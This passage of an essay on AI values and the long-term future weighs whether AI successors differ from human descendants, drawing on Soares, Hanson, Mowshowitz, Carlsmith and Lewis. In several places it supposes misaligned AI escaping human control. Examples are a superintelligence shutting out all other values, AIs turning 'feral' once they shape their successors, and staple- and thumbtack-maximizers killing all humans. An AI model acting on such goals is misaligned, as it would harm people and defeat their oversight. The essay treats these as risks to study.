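| Outcome | Soares's odds | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of the value that was possible | 10 | 14% |
| Less than that, but at least as good as a universe of glorious human civilisations | 50 | 68% |
| Less than that, but at least as good as a universe of fairly happy people like those of 2022 | 2 | 3% |
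| Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| The same, with little or no conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Worse than an empty universe | 1 | 1% |
| About as bad as physically possible | About 0 | About 0% |

But Soares thinks aliens probably would interfere. He estimates that without superintelligence, there is a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually overpower humanity, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that humans keep control. Multiplying that 20% by the 82% in the top two rows gives only about a 16% chance that humans keep control and reach one of the two best outcomes.

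Soares warns that his numbers are off-the-cuff, unstable and not based on a quantitative model. With only one known species that builds technology, nobody could estimate them much better. His ranking is more informative than the odds, and it does not put humans above machines. A superintelligence shapes both the best future and the worst, so he cares mainly about where its goals came from.

An AI could share the human starting point if, for example, a kind woman became an upload and slowly expanded her own mind. She would begin with human values as surely as anyone's child does. Human descendants, on the other hand, could lack some of those values. A hundred people who feel no sympathy for anyone could settle a distant planet and choose embryos that will grow up the same way. Their descendants would have human DNA but lack sympathy, one of the three human qualities that Yudkowsky considers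 most important.

Language models are harder to classify because they are trained on human writing. Hanson told Grace that people are making AIs in their own image, and that ChatGPT already cares about whether *Star Trek* is better than *Star Wars*. Grace thought it could briefly pretend to care. If she is right, ChatGPT has learned the debate from people without coming to love either one as they do.

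### Speed

Some people who accepted Hanson's account of the argument told him that AIs are different because they may change faster than other descendants. He replied that human culture changes quickly too. He also sees no reason to measure change by years rather than by how much the creatures involved experience.

Suppose each generation of minds keeps 98% of what the previous one valued. After 100 generations, about 13% is left. One hundred generations take 2,500 years if a human generation lasts 25 years, but a little over eight years if a company replaces its AI every month. The final loss is the same in both cases, so speed alone can't make one future worthless and the other wonderful.

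The timing of the change matters a great deal to people now alive. As one reader of the review pointed out, descendants with very different values can't kill us, because we will be long dead when they arrive. An AI whose values have drifted as far could exist in our lifetimes. This is a good reason to fear fast change, but it depends on the interests of living people, not on what the distant future contains.

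The speed of change also affects who can adapt. Hanson told Mowshowitz that the economy now doubles about every 15 years. A few centuries ago, he said, it doubled every 1,000 years, and 20,000 years ago it doubled every 250,000 years. He thought "we" would still adapt if it doubled every year. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said the dominant actors in the economy, whoever they might be. If those actors were AIs, they could adapt while humans fell too far behind to catch up.

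But an AI's values need not change faster than a human's. A hospital could run an AI and allow only one small revision to the AI's values every 25 years, which would make them steadier than those of most families. A human government could take all newborns from their parents and raise them to think it a duty to kill the old, which would replace that society's morality in about 20 years.

### Approval at each step

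Perhaps a change in values is acceptable when the people who undergo it, or those who hand over to them, approve of it. Mowshowitz thinks most past changes pass this test. He expects that an average ancient Greek who came to the present would get over the shock and, on reflection, endorse most modern attitudes, including the rejection of slavery.

Hanson listed changes that ancient people might not endorse. Modern people no longer worship the old gods or respect family lineages. They talk back to their elders and care more about romance than about duty to their families. Mowshowitz replied that many of the old attitudes had a practical purpose, so a Greek who learned that worshipping Apollo brought no benefit would be happy to stop. That may be true of some Greeks, but others surely thought that the gods deserved worship even if it brought no benefit, and they would see the present as a terrible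 loss.

If our ancestors would never come to accept our values, our own lineage fails this test. An AI lineage could pass it if its makers showed each new version to people, and to older AIs whose values those people had already checked, and switched it on only when all of them understood it and agreed.

Approval also has to come from the right minds. A paperclip maximizer would approve every successor that made more paperclips. One commenter on the review argued that the danger is a break at the start, when an AI acquires goals that human reflection did not select. The AI might endorse all its later changes, but that would not reassure anyone who had not endorsed the first step. Even a sound first step is not enough, since each generation in the example of gradual loss might gladly give up 2%, and their descendants would still end up with 13%.

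### Kinship

Many people would accept values in a great-grandchild that they would fear in a machine, simply because she is family. Hanson treats this as partiality. He told Grace that people divide the world along many lines, and that the line between humans and AIs arouses especially strong feelings. He compared it to favouring people who stay on Earth over people who leave. Someone might oppose emigration because the emigrants will grow rich and outnumber those who stay, even though both groups are human.

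Comparing AIs to people who emigrate to space helps show how arbitrary some loyalties can be, but it assumes that AIs would be relatives in the way that emigrants are. A parent of emigrants is still related to her grandchildren in space, but she has no such tie to an AI that a company builds.

A woman might have a family tie to some kinds of AI, such as an upload of her daughter. If she had no children, she might have closer relations in a digital future where her own upload lived on than in a biological future where only the descendants of strangers lived.

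Kinship can justify some loyalty to one's own descendants, but Yudkowsky and Soares can't easily use it to explain why an AI's future would be worthless, because they welcome a galaxy of strange minds, most of whom would not be descended from humans. Kinship also wouldn't make a cruel descendant less cruel.

### The power to exclude everyone else

Two cultures with very different values can live side by side if neither can destroy the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could prevent all other values from shaping the future, so no one could correct its mistakes. Human descendants, by contrast, have usually had rivals, critics and rebellious children who could challenge their values.

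Hanson's hope for a long period of mutual influence directly challenges this picture. In a passage that a commenter quotes under the copy of Hanson's review, Maarten Boudry argues that AIs resemble domesticated animals because humans decide which ones to develop and release. Breeders can make dogs friendly by controlling which of them reproduce. By this test, an AI would turn feral once it could decide what its successors would be like. Boudry's comparison is a good reason to keep control over how companies build AIs, but it doesn't suggest that this control will last, especially if AIs do more and more of the building.

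An agent's power can also vary independently of its biology. One AI among millions would pose no threat of this kind if it had no special access to weapons or money and courts could shut it down. A human dynasty with an unbeatable army, perfect surveillance and drugs that stopped ageing could shut out every other set of values for as long as it lasted.

Each of the five differences can therefore separate some descendants from some AIs, but none separates all humans from all machines. Welcoming human change while fearing today's methods of building AI is consistent for someone who judges both by the same test. That person must also be willing to reject some human futures and accept some artificial ones. This position is consistent with what Yudkowsky and Soares say, and it does not favor humans as a species.

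### Would other humans do any better?

If unchecked power is dangerous in the hands of anyone with slightly wrong values, it may be dangerous in the hands of most people. Carlsmith explores this possibility in *An Even Deeper Atheism*. Yudkowsky doesn't trust either nature or intelligence to produce good values, and the deeper atheist of the title doesn't trust other people's values either.

The argument begins with the fragility thesis. Two sets of values may agree in ordinary cases and still disagree wildly about the best possible universe. Carlsmith borrows Alexander's comparison to trains on different lines in the San Francisco area, which share the same track for several stops and then end up on opposite sides of the map. Under nearly every moral theory, people should give to charity and not rob the poor. But Alexander suggests that, at the extreme, one theory leads to a universe full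 of rats on heroin and another to endless hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with hedonium, or with perfect experiences in a simulation. If they would still hold these views after reflection, they are roughly as dangerous as a paperclip maximizer by Yudkowsky's standard. Even people who all wanted hedonium might disagree about which pleasure was perfect, and each group could regard the others' universe as a waste. Selfishness creates a simpler conflict, because if Bob and Sally each want good things only for themselves, each would hate a universe the other had arranged.

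The kind of difference between two sets of values matters more here than Carlsmith's argument suggests. Suppose Ann and Beth each have 100 units of resources, and each unit can produce one unit of either joy or understanding. Ann gives joy a weight of 0.51 and understanding 0.49, and Beth reverses the weights. If they add up the weighted goods, Ann spends everything on joy. Beth scores that future at 49 and her own favourite at 51, so she loses only 4%. If they instead raise each good to the power of its weight and multiply the results, Ann divides the resources almost equally and Beth loses less than 0.1%.

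Now suppose Ann cares only about joy, while Beth multiplies the two goods. Ann again spends everything on joy, so Beth's score is zero. At least in cases this simple, people can differ about how much each good matters without ruining the future for one another, but they need to agree on which goods a worthwhile future can't do without. Carlsmith's friends and Yudkowsky appear to disagree about which goods those are.

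Defenders of Yudkowsky can reply that human values will converge on reflection. People have similar bodies, genes and brains, and they grow up in cultures with much in common, so reflection may lead them to the same values. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Forethought's doubts about convergence suggest that the hypothesis needs a good defence.

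One reader of Soares's 2022 essay defended a version that needs less agreement. He predicted that extrapolating his own wishes would give the same final answers as extrapolating everyone's, partly because he would want the process to consult everyone else. He also expected the universe to have far more resources than his selfish desires would use, leaving the rest for other minds. A dictator with these wishes would be relatively safe. But the defence works only for people who already want to consult others, and some people don't. Carlsmith also asks why engineers couldn't build an AI whose desires have a limit, if human desires can have one.

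Taken to its limit, deeper atheism would have each person trust only herself, and not even herself for long, since a book or a love affair might change her values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and he thinks a great many people would create a much better future than a paperclip maximizer would. He uses it to show that some of the alarm about AI values comes from imagining any single agent as dictator of the universe. Societies have never depended on everyone wanting exactly the same things. They use laws, rivals, and checks and balances to keep anyone from gaining absolute power.

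He doesn't think a balance of power is enough. If one AI wanted staples and another wanted thumbtacks, they might trade peacefully after killing all the humans. People who care about good things need enough power to protect those things, though they don't need to rule.

A commenter warned against turning this into a general fear of powerful strangers. If every additional agent with different values made a person worse off, she would have reason to oppose population growth, since each birth reduces her share of power. Yet most people would not be better off in a world with a tenth as many people. The commenter thinks living among billions of AIs might also be fine, provided they belonged to human culture and did not band together against people. Those are demanding conditions, but they concern how the AIs behave and whom they side with, not whether their values match anyone's exactly.

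### One generation as the master of the rest

People could try to prevent a bad future by fixing the right values in advance. In another essay in the same series, Carlsmith considers the danger of doing this, which C. S. Lewis described in *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis imagined that one age would learn to control human nature through eugenics and scientific education, and would then decide what every later generation valued. He called the few people who made these decisions "conditioners", and he thought the generations after them would have the least power of any humans in history, even if they had wonderful machines.

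Lewis knew that parents have always tried to shape their children's values. He thought it mattered whether they believed themselves bound by the values they taught. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country is telling his son what he thinks is true. If he doubts it but teaches it because the belief is useful, he is manipulating his son. Lewis compared the sincere father to a bird teaching its young to fly, and the insincere one to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

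Lewis believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and thought that any attempt to shape later generations without it would be tyranny. Yudkowsky believes that the standard comes from human minds. Carlsmith therefore sees a resemblance between Lewis's conditioners and the programmers who would set up coherent extrapolated volition. Consulting everyone alive would be fairer than consulting a few programmers, but it would still leave out almost everyone affected. If ten billion people chose for the ten trillion who came after them, they would be outnumbered a thousand to one.

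On this view, the present generation seems to face a choice between tyranny and letting the future "crash". It can't avoid the choice by leaving values alone, at least with AIs, because anyone who builds an AI gives it some values, whether by design or by accident.

Teaching differs from tyranny even if there is no moral law above everyone. A parent can pass on values she sincerely holds and also teach her child to question them, whereas a conditioner would make such questioning impossible. Yudkowsky wants to hand down "metamorals", the standards by which people revise their morals. This puts him closer to the parent, as long as later generations are free to use them.

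Hanson doubts that the present generation should try to control much more than that. He told Grace that it would have been a mistake for people in 1960 to decide what all future computers could be like. Grace answered that people in 1960 did build the computers they wanted at the time. Both points are reasonable, because the engineers of 1960 made choices that shaped later computers but left their successors free to discard those choices.

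The dispute is about when to measure H, the state of human minds, in the equation V = E(H). If E always starts from today's minds, one generation sets the standard for all later ones, which is what Lewis feared. If each generation measures H again, no generation controls the future, but the standard can drift as far as Hanson expects. People alive now could use the first method to guarantee humans a permanent place. Under the second, they could ask their descendants to keep humans around, but the descendants could refuse.
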